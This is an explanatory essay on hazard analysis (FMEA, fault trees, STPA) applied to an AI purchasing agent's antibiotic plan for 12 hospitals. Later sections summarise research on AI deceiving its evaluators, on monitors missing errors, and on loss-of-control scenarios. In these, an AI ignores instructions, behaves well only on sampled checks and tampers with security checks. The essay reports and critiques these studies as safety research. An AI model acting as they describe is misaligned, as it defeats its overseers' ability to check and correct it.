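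Barsalou also generated 10,000 random sets of ratings to compare the two systems. The table put 3,199 of them at High. A team that acted only on RPNs of 100 or more would have missed 249 of these. Real ratings are not random, so the share would differ in practice, but the table flags some severe failures that an RPN cut-off would miss.

It does not prioritize the late delivery, which gets a Low with ratings of 9, 3 and 4. The double payment, rated 3, 8 and 5, gets a Medium. The other three rows are also Low, so the double payment still ranks as the most urgent item in the plan.

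When severity is 9 or 10 and frequency is 2 or 3, the detection score alone decides the priority, which is Low up to 4, Medium for 5 or 6, and High from 7. The late delivery is therefore Low only because its detection score is 4, which assumes that software will flag the missing delivery. According to Quality Digest (2020), a check by a person cannot score better than 6 under the handbook's rules for manufacturing. If the hospitals were relying on a storeroom worker to notice, the late delivery would be at least a Medium.

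Even if the detection score of 4 is correct, it is a poor reason to stop worrying, because detecting that the drug has not arrived does not supply it. According to the same Quality Digest article, carmakers had a rule before 2019 that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its RPN. The new handbook recommends that managers look at such failures only when the priority is High or Medium. If the priority is Low, the team may write that no further action is required, according to Panyukov and colleagues.

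The older rule is safer for plans that could kill someone. The hospitals could use the table to sort the less serious failures and send every row with a severity of 9 or 10 to the reviewer. Here, those rows would be the late delivery and the supplier that cannot meet the full amount.

### FMEA for AI agents

The antibiotic worksheet treats the agent's plan like any other purchasing process. Engineers have also begun to apply FMEA to the AI systems themselves. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that lists the ways an AI system can fail, their causes, the signs an operator could observe, and the controls that could limit the damage. Agents can also fail in planning and action, and groups of agents can fail in communication. The analysis also covers the people around the system, who may trust its output too readily or not know whom to alert.

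*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sketches an FMEA table row for a much larger danger. The component is the training meant to make an AI behave well, for example by rewarding answers people approve of. The failure mode is that the AI learns to deceive the people who judge it, and the effect is that it later takes harmful actions on its own. The paper rates severity as catastrophic, frequency as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low.

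Nobody has the data to rate that frequency, so a team would have to guess, and the guess would determine the result in the Action Priority table. When severity and detection are both 10, a frequency of 1 gives a Low priority and a frequency of 2 gives a High priority. The handbook reserves 1 for failures that are physically impossible, so a team that thinks deception is possible at all should end up with a High priority.

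Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used a form of FMEA to sort an AI system's failures while it was running. The system did part of a financial audit, searching a company's documents for unrecorded debts and for later events that affect the accounts. The researchers made 120 bundles of artificial documents, planted errors in them under controlled conditions, and ran the system 220 times. They knew that the system was an early version whose stages did not fit together properly.

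Automatic monitors looked for anomalies within each run, compared runs with one another, and checked the connections between stages. Fixed rules then rated the severity of each finding as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. Catastrophic and critical findings went to people. The rules rated 10,210 findings as marginal and 243 as critical, so people had to investigate only about one in 43. The critical findings came from comparing runs, and made up 24 percent of what that comparison found. The check on connections found the same gap between stages every time.

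But the monitors could not tell documents with planted errors from clean ones. Boston and colleagues conclude that the faults between stages obscured the smaller mistakes, and that developers should fix those faults first. That is sensible advice for a system like theirs, but the saving in human effort is weak evidence of safety, because the researchers measured how many findings people no longer had to read, and the monitors had already missed the errors an auditor would most want to know about. Their method also starts from failures that have already happened, so it comes too late to veto a plan.

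### One failure at a time, and only failures

Each row of an FMEA worksheet starts with a failure, so there is no natural place to record harm from a plan that works as intended. For example, the agent's emergency orders after a failed delivery may all succeed and still leave a small clinic elsewhere without the drug. An analyst could list "orders more than its share" as the failure, but only after thinking of the clinic. System-theoretic process analysis handles such cases more directly.

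Each row also assumes that everything else is working. Barsalou lists this among the method's weaknesses, and it matters particularly for AI agents. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a large study of faults in real agent software, found that failures rarely stay within one component.

In the antibiotic plan, two rows that look mild can combine to cause a serious shortage. Suppose one hospital's records overstate its stock by three days. This alone is a small problem, because the hospital can borrow from the other eleven. A delivery five days late is also harmless by itself, because the hospitals hold seven days of stock. But if both happen at once, the hospital runs out on the fourth day and asks the others for help. They each have three days left and don't know when the lorry will come, so they may well refuse.

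## Working backward from the harm: fault trees

An analyst who starts with the hospital that ran out and asks how it happened is likely to find the overstated records and the late lorry together. A fault tree is a diagram of this reasoning, with one unwanted event at the top and, below it, the combinations of causes that would produce it.

According to *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ericson, 2000), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories developed the method for the US Air Force in about 1961 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing then applied it to the whole Minuteman system and, from about 1966, to commercial aircraft. The best-known guide, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), sets out the rules for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose 1975 Reactor Safety Study had relied on fault trees.

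### Building the tree

Engineers call the unwanted event the top event. Vesely and colleagues warn that a very general top event makes the analysis unmanageable, while a very specific one leaves out too much of the system. The Minuteman analysts needed only three top events: an unintended programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor, and a faulty launch.

The wording of the top event also matters. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) compares two top events for a pipe that runs from a water source through two valves. A fault at the source or at either valve can stop the water from arriving, but all three must go wrong for water to arrive when it should not. Similarly, "one hospital runs out" could result from bad records in a single storeroom, while "all 12 hospitals run out" needs a cause that reaches all of them. The trees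 below use "all 12 hospitals run out" over one year, which is the most severe form of H1 on the hospitals' list of hazards.

The analyst then asks what would directly cause the top event and connects those causes to it through a gate. An AND gate means the event above it happens only if every event below it happens. An OR gate means any one of them is enough.

A supplier's failure empties the storerooms only if it lasts longer than the stock, so it is a mistake to put "a supplier fails" under an OR gate just below the top event. Vesely and colleagues have a test that catches this mistake. Events under an OR gate should be more specific versions of the event above, as "the supplier stops delivering because of a strike" is of "the supplier stops delivering". If they are causes of it instead, the tree is probably missing an AND gate.

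Under the same guide, the analyst must trace causes in small steps. An analyst looking into why a ward has no antibiotic might go straight to "the hospital has none" and miss cases where the boxes are in the storeroom but nobody has brought them up. The analyst also cannot count on luck, such as by assuming that a supplier happened to send a double order the week before.

The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further, often because nobody has data on anything more detailed. With two suppliers and 30 days of stock, the tree looks like this:

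- All 12 hospitals run out (AND)
  - Neither supplier delivers (AND)
    - Supplier A fails: 0.05
    - Supplier B fails: 0.05
  - The outage outlasts 30 days of stock: 0.2

The probabilities are invented. Each supplier's probability is its chance of failing in a given year. The stock's probability, 0.2, is the chance that an outage, once begun, lasts more than 30 days. The agent's plan removes Supplier B from the tree and changes the last event to "the outage outlasts 7 days of stock", with a probability of 0.6.

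Stamatelatos and colleagues call it bad practice to build the tree by joining up the rows of the FMEA worksheet, because the rows do not record how the failures relate to one another. A worksheet can still serve as a check on a finished tree. Here, it has a row for a supplier that cannot deliver the full amount, which the tree leaves out. The tree also leaves out an epidemic that uses up the stock. A fault tree covers only the causes the analyst finds credible, and this one is deliberately small so that the sums are easy to follow.

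### Sixty times as likely

Two events are independent if neither makes the other more or less likely. When the events under an AND gate are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities:

- Two suppliers, 30 days: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005
- One supplier, 7 days: 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

The hospitals would run out about once in 2,000 years under the old arrangement and once in 33 years under the plan, or 60 times as often. Dropping Supplier B multiplies the risk by 20, and cutting the stock multiplies it by 3. On these figures, a reviewer might compromise by letting the agent cut the stock if it keeps both suppliers. The risk would then be 0.0015 a year, or about once in 670 years.

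### The factory behind both suppliers

The multiplication is correct only if the suppliers fail independently. If both buy the drug from the same factory and put their own labels on it, a breakdown there would stop both deliveries at once. Engineers call this a common cause, meaning one event that disables several safeguards the analyst had assumed would fail independently. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the mundane example of a set of valves that someone installed backwards, which nobody noticed because nobody tested them afterwards.

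Let the factory fail with a probability of 0.02 a year, and let each supplier's 0.05 cover only its own troubles, such as a strike. "Neither supplier delivers" now needs an OR gate, with "the factory fails" on one side and "both suppliers fail for their own reasons" on the other. For an OR gate, the analyst adds the probabilities and takes off the overlap, so as not to count twice the years in which both things happen. Multiplying by 0.98, the chance that the factory keeps running, does this:

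- Two suppliers, 30 days: (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05) × 0.2 = about 0.0045
- One supplier, 7 days: (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) × 0.6 = about 0.041

The correction makes little difference for events this rare. Vesely and colleagues say that adding the probabilities is accurate to within about 10 percent when each is below 0.1, and that any error overestimates the total.

The plan is now about 9 times worse than the old arrangement, rather than 60 times. The plan's own risk has risen from 0.03 to 0.041, but the old arrangement's risk is 9 times higher than in the first calculation. That calculation had Supplier B failing in one year out of 20, whatever happened to Supplier A. Because the two suppliers share a factory, there is about a one in three chance that Supplier B stops delivering when Supplier A does.

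The compromise also looks different:

| Arrangement | Yearly risk, separate factories | Yearly risk, shared factory |
|---|---|---|
| Two suppliers, 30 days | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |
| Two suppliers, 7 days | 0.0015 | 0.0135 |
| One supplier, 30 days | 0.0100 | 0.0138 |
| One supplier, 7 days | 0.0300 | 0.0414 |

Cutting the stock alone now raises the risk almost exactly as much as dropping a supplier alone. Either change roughly triples it.

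An analyst could easily leave out the factory, because the hospitals do not control it and it lies outside their system boundary. Vesely and colleagues show how much such an omission can matter. Suppose a part has a one in a thousand probability of failing, and engineers add a duplicate to reduce the risk to one in a million. If an event outside the boundary with a probability of one in ten thousand would also cause the failure, the system is about 100 times less safe than calculated.

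They recommend searching for common causes systematically. The analyst takes a list of things that parts might share, such as manufacturer, location, flooding, maintenance and energy sources, labels each basic event under each heading, and looks for combinations of events whose labels match. The hospitals could write down the factory, port and haulage firm that each supplier uses, and could find out most of this by asking, but deciding which matches are dangerous takes longer.

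The figures for the shared factory still assume that its outages last no longer than a supplier's, which is doubtful because a factory that burns down may take a year to rebuild. If its outages always outlast the stock, the risk is about 0.020 under the old arrangement and 0.049 under the plan, so the plan is only 2.4 times worse. Vesely and colleagues say that when an analyst has ignored such dependencies, the results are useful for comparing designs but not as absolute probabilities. The antibiotic example suggests that even comparisons need care, because the three calculations made the same plan 60, 9 and 2.4 times worse. The added risk varied much less, from 2.9 to 3.7 percentage points a year. A reviewer should ask for the added risk as well as the ratio.

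### Minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event. If any event in the set does not happen, the others are not enough. To find these sets, the analyst writes the tree as an equation, with a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND, and multiplies out the brackets. Let F be a failure of the shared factory, A and B the suppliers' own failures, and L30 and L7 outages that outlast 30 and 7 days of stock:

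- Old arrangement: (F + A·B)·L30 = F·L30 + A·B·L30
- Agent's plan: (F + A)·L7 = F·L7 + A·L7

Each term on the right is a minimal cut set. Before the factory came into the trees, each had only one: A·B·L30 for the old arrangement and A·L7 for the plan. With the factory, there are four in all:

| Cause of the outage | Old arrangement | Agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Shared factory | Factory fails, outage outlasts 30 days (adds 0.0040) | Factory fails, outage outlasts 7 days (adds 0.0120) |
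| Suppliers' own troubles | A fails, B fails, outage outlasts 30 days (adds 0.0005) | A fails, outage outlasts 7 days (adds 0.0294) |

A reviewer who saw only the probabilities would know how risky the plan is, but not how to reduce the risk. The two compromises both have a risk of about 0.014, but they need different remedies. If the hospitals keep both suppliers and cut the stock, nearly 90 percent of the risk comes from the factory, so the best remedy is to replace one supplier with a firm that uses a different factory. If they drop a supplier and keep the stock, about 70 percent comes from Supplier A's own problems, so any second supplier would help, even one that uses the same factory.

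Every cut set also includes a long outage, so a larger stock protects the hospitals against every cause in the tree. The agent proposes to cut the stock, even though it is the only safeguard that always helps. A second supplier, for example, does nothing about the factory failure.

Finding the cut sets doesn't require knowing the probabilities. They are the same whether the chance of a factory failure is 0.002 or 0.2. This is useful when the probabilities are guesses, when the AI that wrote the plan supplied them, or when an organisation doesn't trust them. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back that NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. NASA relied on FMEA and other non-numerical methods instead. It could also have kept fault trees and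 used them only for their cut sets.

Analysts without good data often rank cut sets by size, smallest first. If every basic event has a probability of one in a thousand, a set of two has a probability of one in a million and a set of three one in a billion. Vesely and colleagues call this ranking only a general indication, and the antibiotic plan shows why. Both of its cut sets contain two events, so the plan would satisfy a rule that no single failure may cause a shortage. But a 7-day stock is a weak safeguard, because 60 percent of outages last longer than that.

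### Starting from the patient

Fault trees are well suited to finding indirect harm because the analyst starts with the harm to the victim and works backward to its causes. A failure at the shared factory goes into the tree just as a mistake in the hospitals' own storeroom does, even if the hospitals have never dealt with the company that owns the factory, because either can leave a patient without the drug.

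The analyst also does not have to find anything wrong with the agent's steps. Dropping a supplier and holding less stock are not failures, so neither appears in the tree as an event. To see the plan's effect, the analyst draws one tree for the hospitals as they are and another for the hospitals under the plan. Comparing the two shows that the plan has removed an event from an AND gate, so fewer things have to go wrong for the harm to occur, and has made a remaining event three times as likely.

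These trees stop at the empty storerooms, before any patient has come to harm. Engineers trace what happens next with an event tree, which runs forward from a starting event and splits at each point where something could go well or badly. Suppose the hospitals have run out of the drug. Other hospitals may or may not be able to lend them some, and if they cannot, a substitute may or may not work for a given patient. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome, such as a short delay, a postponed operation or a death, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along the path to get the chance of that outcome. Each probability depends on what has already happened. Borrowing is a good safeguard if Supplier A's drivers are on strike, but a poor one if the shared factory has burned down and every hospital in the region is short. Analysts often use fault trees to calculate the probabilities at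 the splits. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a full analysis of the Space Shuttle could involve tens of thousands of paths and hundreds of fault trees.

### Timing, feedback and harms nobody named

Ordinary AND gates ignore timing, so the calculation counts the two suppliers as failing together whenever both fail in the same year. But if Supplier A stops delivering in March and recovers before Supplier B stops in October, the hospitals never run out. The original figure of 0.0005 was therefore too high, and the plan was more than 60 times worse if the suppliers were independent.

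The order of events can also matter. Vesely and colleagues describe how the Civil War general Beauregard sent an officer a message and then two amended versions, each with a different rider. All three arrived, but in the wrong order, which affected the battle. The purchasing agent could make a similar mistake by cancelling Supplier B's contract before Supplier A has confirmed that it can deliver the full amount. Reversing those two steps would be much safer. Fault trees have a special gate for events that must happen in a particular order, which Vesely and colleagues say analysts seldom need. That may be true of pumps and valves, but reviewers of an AI agent's plan should expect to need the gate more often, because the plan is itself a sequence of steps.

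Feedback is harder to fit in. Suppose wards hear that the antibiotic is running low and start keeping boxes in their own cupboards. The storeroom runs lower, and more wards hear about it and do the same. In a fault tree, "the storeroom runs low" would appear below "wards hoard the drug", which would appear below "the storeroom runs low", and so on without end. Analysts have to cut such a loop before they can calculate anything. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain how to do this, but the tree then no longer shows how a small shortage becomes a large one.

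Events in a fault tree also either happen or do not. This works better for a missile launch than for L3, the loss of an antibiotic that used to work, because resistance spreads gradually. An analyst could choose a threshold, such as "the drug fails in one infection out of five", but would then treat a plan that raises the failure rate to 19 percent as harmless.

The most serious limit of fault trees is that someone has to name the top event first. Ericson says that fault tree analysis is not hazard analysis, because it finds the root causes of an event that somebody has already identified. The broader definition used here includes it, but the limit still applies. The trees for the antibiotic contain nothing about the small clinic that the agent's emergency orders leave without the drug. An analyst who had thought of the clinic could draw a tree for that harm, with "the clinic cannot buy the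 antibiotic" at the top. The events below it would include the agent ordering what the hospitals need and the wholesalers delivering on time. Fault trees can represent harms like this one, which occur even though every part does its job.

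## Finding harm when nothing breaks: systems-theoretic process analysis

To find harms like the one to the small clinic, an analyst using STPA starts with the instructions that people and machines give one another and asks when each would be dangerous, even if carried out perfectly. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the method, justifies this approach in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) by arguing that more and more accidents come from parts that all work as designed but affect one another in unsafe ways.

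### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars stopped a ferry service in Washington State. The rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as a car parked on a moving ferry does. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferries stood idle until enough tow trucks arrived, even though the devices and the ferries had all worked as intended.

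Leveson's main example is a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor with new catalyst pellets. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the pellets. It did react, and gave off gas. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, a protection system closed the line to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded, even though the safety devices had all worked as designed until then.

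Even if a bad design counts as a kind of failure, as an engineer who prefers the older methods could argue, an FMEA team would still have to list the correct operation of a safety device as a way of failing. A better objection is that Leveson's cases show that such accidents happen and can be serious, but not what share of all accidents they make up.

According to Leveson, software rarely breaks, and it does harm mostly by doing what its developers intended in a situation they had not foreseen. This describes conventional software better than AI agents, which also make plain mistakes, but an agent that makes no mistakes can still do harm by following a bad rule.

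### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), holds that an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, which she calls safety constraints. The older view treats an accident as a chain of failures, which engineers prevent by making parts more reliable or putting barriers between failures. At Moerdijk, one safety constraint was that the reactor pressure must stay below a certain level. Either a broken valve or a flare line that closed at the wrong moment could push the pressure above that level.

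The theory uses four terms from control engineering, which Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, applies to the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999:

- A **controller** is a person or machine that gives instructions. Here it was the software in charge of the landing engines.
- A **control action** is an instruction, such as "shut down the engines".
- **Feedback** is the information that comes back to the controller. Sensors on the lander's legs sent a signal when they touched the ground.
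- A **process model** is the controller's picture of what it controls. The software's picture was either "in the air" or "on the ground".

When the legs unfolded, the vibration set off the sensors. The process model changed to "on the ground", and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers expected the false signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them.

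People have process models too. The Moerdijk operators thought that alarms and swings in pressure were normal during a restart. They also thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat. Earlier tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

Missing feedback can cause trouble even when the controller is highly skilled. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so the pilots braked harder and for longer. Adding the dip was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals, which would have left the feedback missing.

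Managers and regulators are controllers too. In 1984, gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant's gas scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration and alarms all failed to protect them. Leveson's chapter in *An STPA Primer* (2013) traces these failures to financial pressure, which led to less maintenance and to someone turning off the refrigeration. It would have been an extraordinary coincidence for all of these safeguards to fail independently. Fault tree analysts would call the financial pressure a common cause, but they would have to think to examine the budget to find it, whereas STPA analysts include managers in their diagram from the start.

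### Drawing the control structure

STPA has four steps. The analyst chooses the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and writes loss scenarios that explain how harm could happen. The hospitals took the first step when they listed their losses and two hazards: running short of the antibiotic (H1) and taking supplies that patients elsewhere need (H2).

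A control structure is a diagram with the controllers that have the most authority at the top. Arrows pointing down stand for control actions, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback. To carry out the plan, suppose the hospitals run 12 copies of the purchasing agent, one for each storeroom. From top to bottom, the diagram would contain:

- **Managers**, who give the agents a budget and a stock target. One of them is the reviewer, who can veto a plan. They receive monthly reports on spending and staffing.
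- **Purchasing agents**, which each order for one hospital. They receive counts from their own storerooms, delivery notes and public notices about drug shortages.
- **The supplier**, which fills orders in the sequence in which they arrive.
- **Pharmacists**, who decide which patients get the antibiotic when it runs low. They see the count for their own hospital.
- **Ward staff**, who give the drug and see what happens to the patients.

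A downward arrow represents a command, which the recipient may not obey. For example, the supplier may ignore an order or fill half of it. The analyst considers such cases in the last step.

Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the diagram can be enough to make some flaws obvious. In this diagram, no arrow shows the agents receiving information about how much the supplier can ship, and none connects one agent to another. Ward staff would be the first to know that patients were missing doses, but they have no way to tell the agents, and the managers would see only that spending had gone down.

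The human veto is also a control action, and the analyst can examine it like any other. The reviewer's feedback is the text of the plan, which mentions savings and new nurses, so the reviewer's process model contains both. Even a reviewer with excellent judgment could approve the plan, because no feedback path in the diagram provides the information that would justify a veto.

### Four questions about "buy more"

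In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks four questions about it. Could it lead to a hazard if the controller does not give it, if the controller gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long? Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete. For the agents' instruction "buy more", meaning a weekly order above the usual amount, the answers might be:

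| Question | When the instruction is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The storeroom will run out before the next delivery, and the agent keeps to its usual order | H1 |
| Given | The agent raises its order when the combined orders are more than the supplier can ship | H1, H2 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent raises its order with two days of stock left, when delivery takes five | H1 |
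| Stopped too soon | The agent goes back to its usual order before the storeroom has refilled | H1 |
| Kept up too long | The agent goes on ordering extra after the storeroom has refilled | H1, H2 |

Each entry specifies when the instruction is dangerous, since nobody would let an agent buy more if doing so were always dangerous. An entry also has to describe the actual situation rather than what the controller believes about it. "The agent orders extra because it wrongly expects a shortage" confuses an unsafe control action with one of its possible causes, and an analyst who writes that is likely to overlook the other causes.

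The analyst keeps an entry even if a safeguard exists. For example, a bad order at one hospital stays in the analysis even though hospitals can lend one another packs. Leveson and Thomas argue that STPA is a worst-case method and that the safeguard may not work. They add that nobody would deliberately design a controller to give unsafe instructions just because a backup exists.

### Twelve sensible orders

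The last step is to ask why an unsafe control action would occur. The second row of the table is the least obvious because buying more looks cautious.

Suppose each hospital uses 80 packs a week and keeps another 80, a 7-day supply, in stock. Together the hospitals order 960 packs a week, and the supplier can ship 1,200. A regulator then publishes a notice that the antibiotic may run short. Each agent's rule is to double its order after such a notice, so the supplier receives orders for 1,920 packs. It fills them in sequence. Seven hospitals get the 160 packs they ordered, the eighth gets the remaining 80, and four get nothing.

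| | Packs before delivery | Delivered | Used in the week | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first seven hospitals | 80 | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| The eighth hospital | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Each of the last four hospitals | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| All 12 together | 960 | 1,200 | 960 | 1,200 |

At the end of the week, the group has 240 more packs than it started with, but four of its hospitals have none. There was no shortage before the shortage notice went up. If the notice is still up and the agents repeat the same orders in the same sequence, those four hospitals will have none of the drug for the whole of the next week. The first seven will end that week with 240 packs each, enough for three weeks.

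An FMEA worksheet would have a row for the ordering step, listing failures such as an order that is not sent or is for the wrong amount. Here, every order was sent for the amount the rule required and reached a supplier that shipped all it could. For the same reason, there would be no failures to put under the gates of a fault tree. The tree for this plan also had "all 12 hospitals run out" as its top event, but here eight hospitals have at least as much stock as before.

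Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem either. If one agent doubled its order, the total would be 1,040 packs, and the supplier could fill every order. If three agents doubled their orders, the total would be exactly 1,200, which the supplier could still fill. A trial at three hospitals would therefore show no shortage. *An STPA Primer* gives gridlock as an example of a property of a whole road system that nobody can predict by looking at individual cars. The shortage similarly depends on the agents' combined orders.

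Both changes in the agent's plan make the scenario worse. With 30 days of stock, the last four hospitals could have gone four weeks without a delivery, long enough for someone to notice. With a second supplier of the same size, the hospitals could have received all 1,920 packs. A reviewer could learn this from the scenario without knowing how likely either supplier is to fail.

An analyst using STPA still has to find the scenario by asking what happens when many controllers give instructions to the same supplier. The diagram makes that question hard to miss because it shows 12 agents above one supplier, with no arrows between the agents. Leveson's chapter in the *Primer* identifies this situation as a source of accidents, because controllers with different process models can give conflicting instructions. Here, each agent's process model includes its own storeroom and the notice, but no information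 about the other 11 orders.

Analysts also write loss scenarios for safe control actions that are not carried out properly. One agent might increase its order in time, but the supplier's website might record the change for the following week. If the agent then assumes that the packs are on their way, it will not order from anyone else. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which the controller assumes that its earlier instruction worked, especially when no feedback would show that it failed.

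### Turning the scenario into a rule

The analyst gets a safety constraint by reversing the unsafe control action. "The agent raises its order when the combined orders are more than the supplier can ship" becomes:

- **An agent must not raise its order when the combined orders are more than the supplier can ship.**

No agent could obey this constraint yet, because none of them gets feedback on the combined orders or the supplier's limit. Someone has to collect both figures and pass them to the agents, or set a limit for them.

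The simplest limit is an equal share. With 1,200 packs for 12 hospitals, each agent could order up to 100 while a notice is in force. Every hospital would then meet its needs and add 20 packs a week to its stock. The limit would help even more in a real shortage. If the supplier could ship only 720 packs and every agent doubled its order, four hospitals would get their full orders, a fifth would get part of its order, and seven would get nothing. With equal shares of 60, every hospital would fall short by 20 packs a week, and its stock would cover the gap for four weeks.

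A limit of 100 does not remove H2. If other buyers normally take the supplier's remaining 240 packs, the 12 hospitals would take those too, and the small clinic would get none. A limit of 80 would protect the clinic but would not let the hospitals build up extra stock. The choice depends on whose patients count. L1 and L2 cover patients anywhere, so the hospitals have already agreed in writing that the clinic's patients count. A limit of 80 fits that agreement better.

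Leveson and Thomas also recommend a constraint for when prevention fails. For the hospitals, this constraint could be that if any storeroom falls below three days of stock while another holds more than seven, someone must detect this and move packs between them. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a specific solution this early, since a better one may turn up. Once the hospitals choose a limit, though, software can check every order against it. The work on a calendar assistant mentioned earlier turns STPA results into rules of that kind.

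### Loss of control of AI systems

The purchasing agents do what people told them to do. Many researchers worry more about AI that escapes human control, and Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use Leveson's theory to organise those worries. They consider a simple arrangement in which people oversee a system that contains an AI, and go through each part of the control loop asking how an AI could cause it to stop working:

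| Part of the loop | How people could lose control |
|---|---|
| How the controllers decide | Nobody has set adequate limits, or the limits are out of date; people depend on the AI too much to switch it off; they relax the rules after a lucky spell without accidents; the AI acts too fast for them |
| The controllers' process model | They think the AI has the goal they intended, but it has another; it behaves well only while they test it; they over- or underestimate its abilities; its surroundings change and they do not notice |
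| The system that contains the AI | The AI ignores instructions that conflict with its goals or priorities, or that it judges to be dangerous |
| The channels for instructions and feedback | The AI manipulates the security check so that a genuine controller looks like an imposter |

The arrangement makes it easier to see what a proposed safeguard would do. For example, better tests could correct a mistaken process model, but they would not help people who know the AI is dangerous and cannot accept the losses from turning it off.

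Barrett and colleagues apply their table to a fictional intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' messages and flags possible bomb plots. Staff check samples of both flagged and unflagged messages. In one scenario, they tell the AI always to flag a certain word. The AI works out that this would produce far too many false alarms and does not comply. The staff find unflagged messages containing the word in their samples and make the AI follow the instruction, which makes a missed bomb more likely. In another scenario, the AI predicts which messages the staff will sample and behaves well only on those. The AI looks worse in the samples when it is helping than when it is deceiving its controllers, so the staff could not tell which situation they are in by taking more samples of the same kind.

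The paper also describes how controls weaken while nothing goes wrong. People become complacent, and their picture of the system grows out of date. A trigger is then enough to cause an accident, and investigators who concentrate on the trigger leave the weakness in place. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a review of every change to the system. The hospitals' limit on orders could easily weaken in this way, because somebody may well raise it after two years without a shortage.

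The paper is more useful as a set of prompts than as evidence about how people will lose control. The team compiled the table by reasoning, calls it preliminary, and did not compare it with other frameworks. They found that many of its rows applied to a case they had invented, which is a weak test. They also left out systems with several AI agents, AI systems that act as controllers, and effects between systems. The first two exclusions would rule out the simultaneous orders.

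STAMP also uses "loss of control" unusually broadly, to cover any failure to keep a system within its safety constraints. The International AI Safety Report, which Barrett and colleagues quote, uses the term only for AI that operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 12 purchasing agents would meet the broad definition, although a manager could stop them with a phone call. The broad definition helps analysts find problems early, but a count of "loss of control scenarios" in an STPA report is not by itself a reason for alarm.

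Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the method can cope with AI far more capable than people. They argue that even if no control structure could contain such a system, trying to draw one could show designers that the system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. This is a fair answer if designers can see the problem in the diagram, but if an AI deceives its controllers, every arrow in their diagram might seem to work.

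### Long lists, no probabilities and a diagram someone has to draw

A common complaint about STPA is that it produces too much output. If a plan has ten control actions, the four questions give 40 boxes. With two unsafe control actions in each box and five scenarios for each of those, the analyst has 400 scenarios. The study of trail recommendations had more than a thousand hazards before it reached the scenario stage.

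Thomas proposes working from the top down. The analyst writes a few broad scenarios, looks for a remedy for each, and goes into detail only when they can't find one. For example, the limit on orders prevents the pile-up whether the notice is true, false or misread, so the analyst doesn't have to write a scenario for each case. Thomas reports shorter and less repetitive results, but also says that the approach takes longer to learn and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out. These observations are about Thomas's own method, and Thomas gives no figures for them.

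Leveson and Thomas also point out that every result traces back to a loss, so analysts can rank the results by how bad the loss is. This helps less in a hospital, where almost anything can lead to a death under worst-case conditions, so most of the 400 scenarios would share the top rank.

STPA does not supply the probabilities that would break the tie. Leveson and Thomas argue that nobody can know how likely a hazard is before the design exists, and that estimates remain unreliable afterwards if the system depends on software. They say engineers on real projects often dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely even though STPA had found realistic ways for them to occur. In one of their examples, a manufacturer calculated that cells in its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight-hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Leveson would define risk by how well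 the controls enforce the safety constraints.

That defence is a strong argument against false precision, but a reviewer choosing between two plans still needs some idea of how often each would hurt people. A reviewer who knows only that the controls are weak cannot tell whether to spend money on a second supplier or on a better storeroom count. Sometimes the missing frequency is easy to find. Once a notice appears and 12 agents double their orders, the shortage follows by arithmetic, so the only uncertainty is how often such notices appear, which the hospitals could count in the regulator's records. It makes sense to use STPA to find the scenarios and then estimate frequencies where records exist.

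The results also depend on who draws the control structure. Leveson and Thomas reply that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference. If an analyst labels a control action as feedback, they will miss it in the third step, but the fourth step covers missing and late feedback and should lead to the same scenario.

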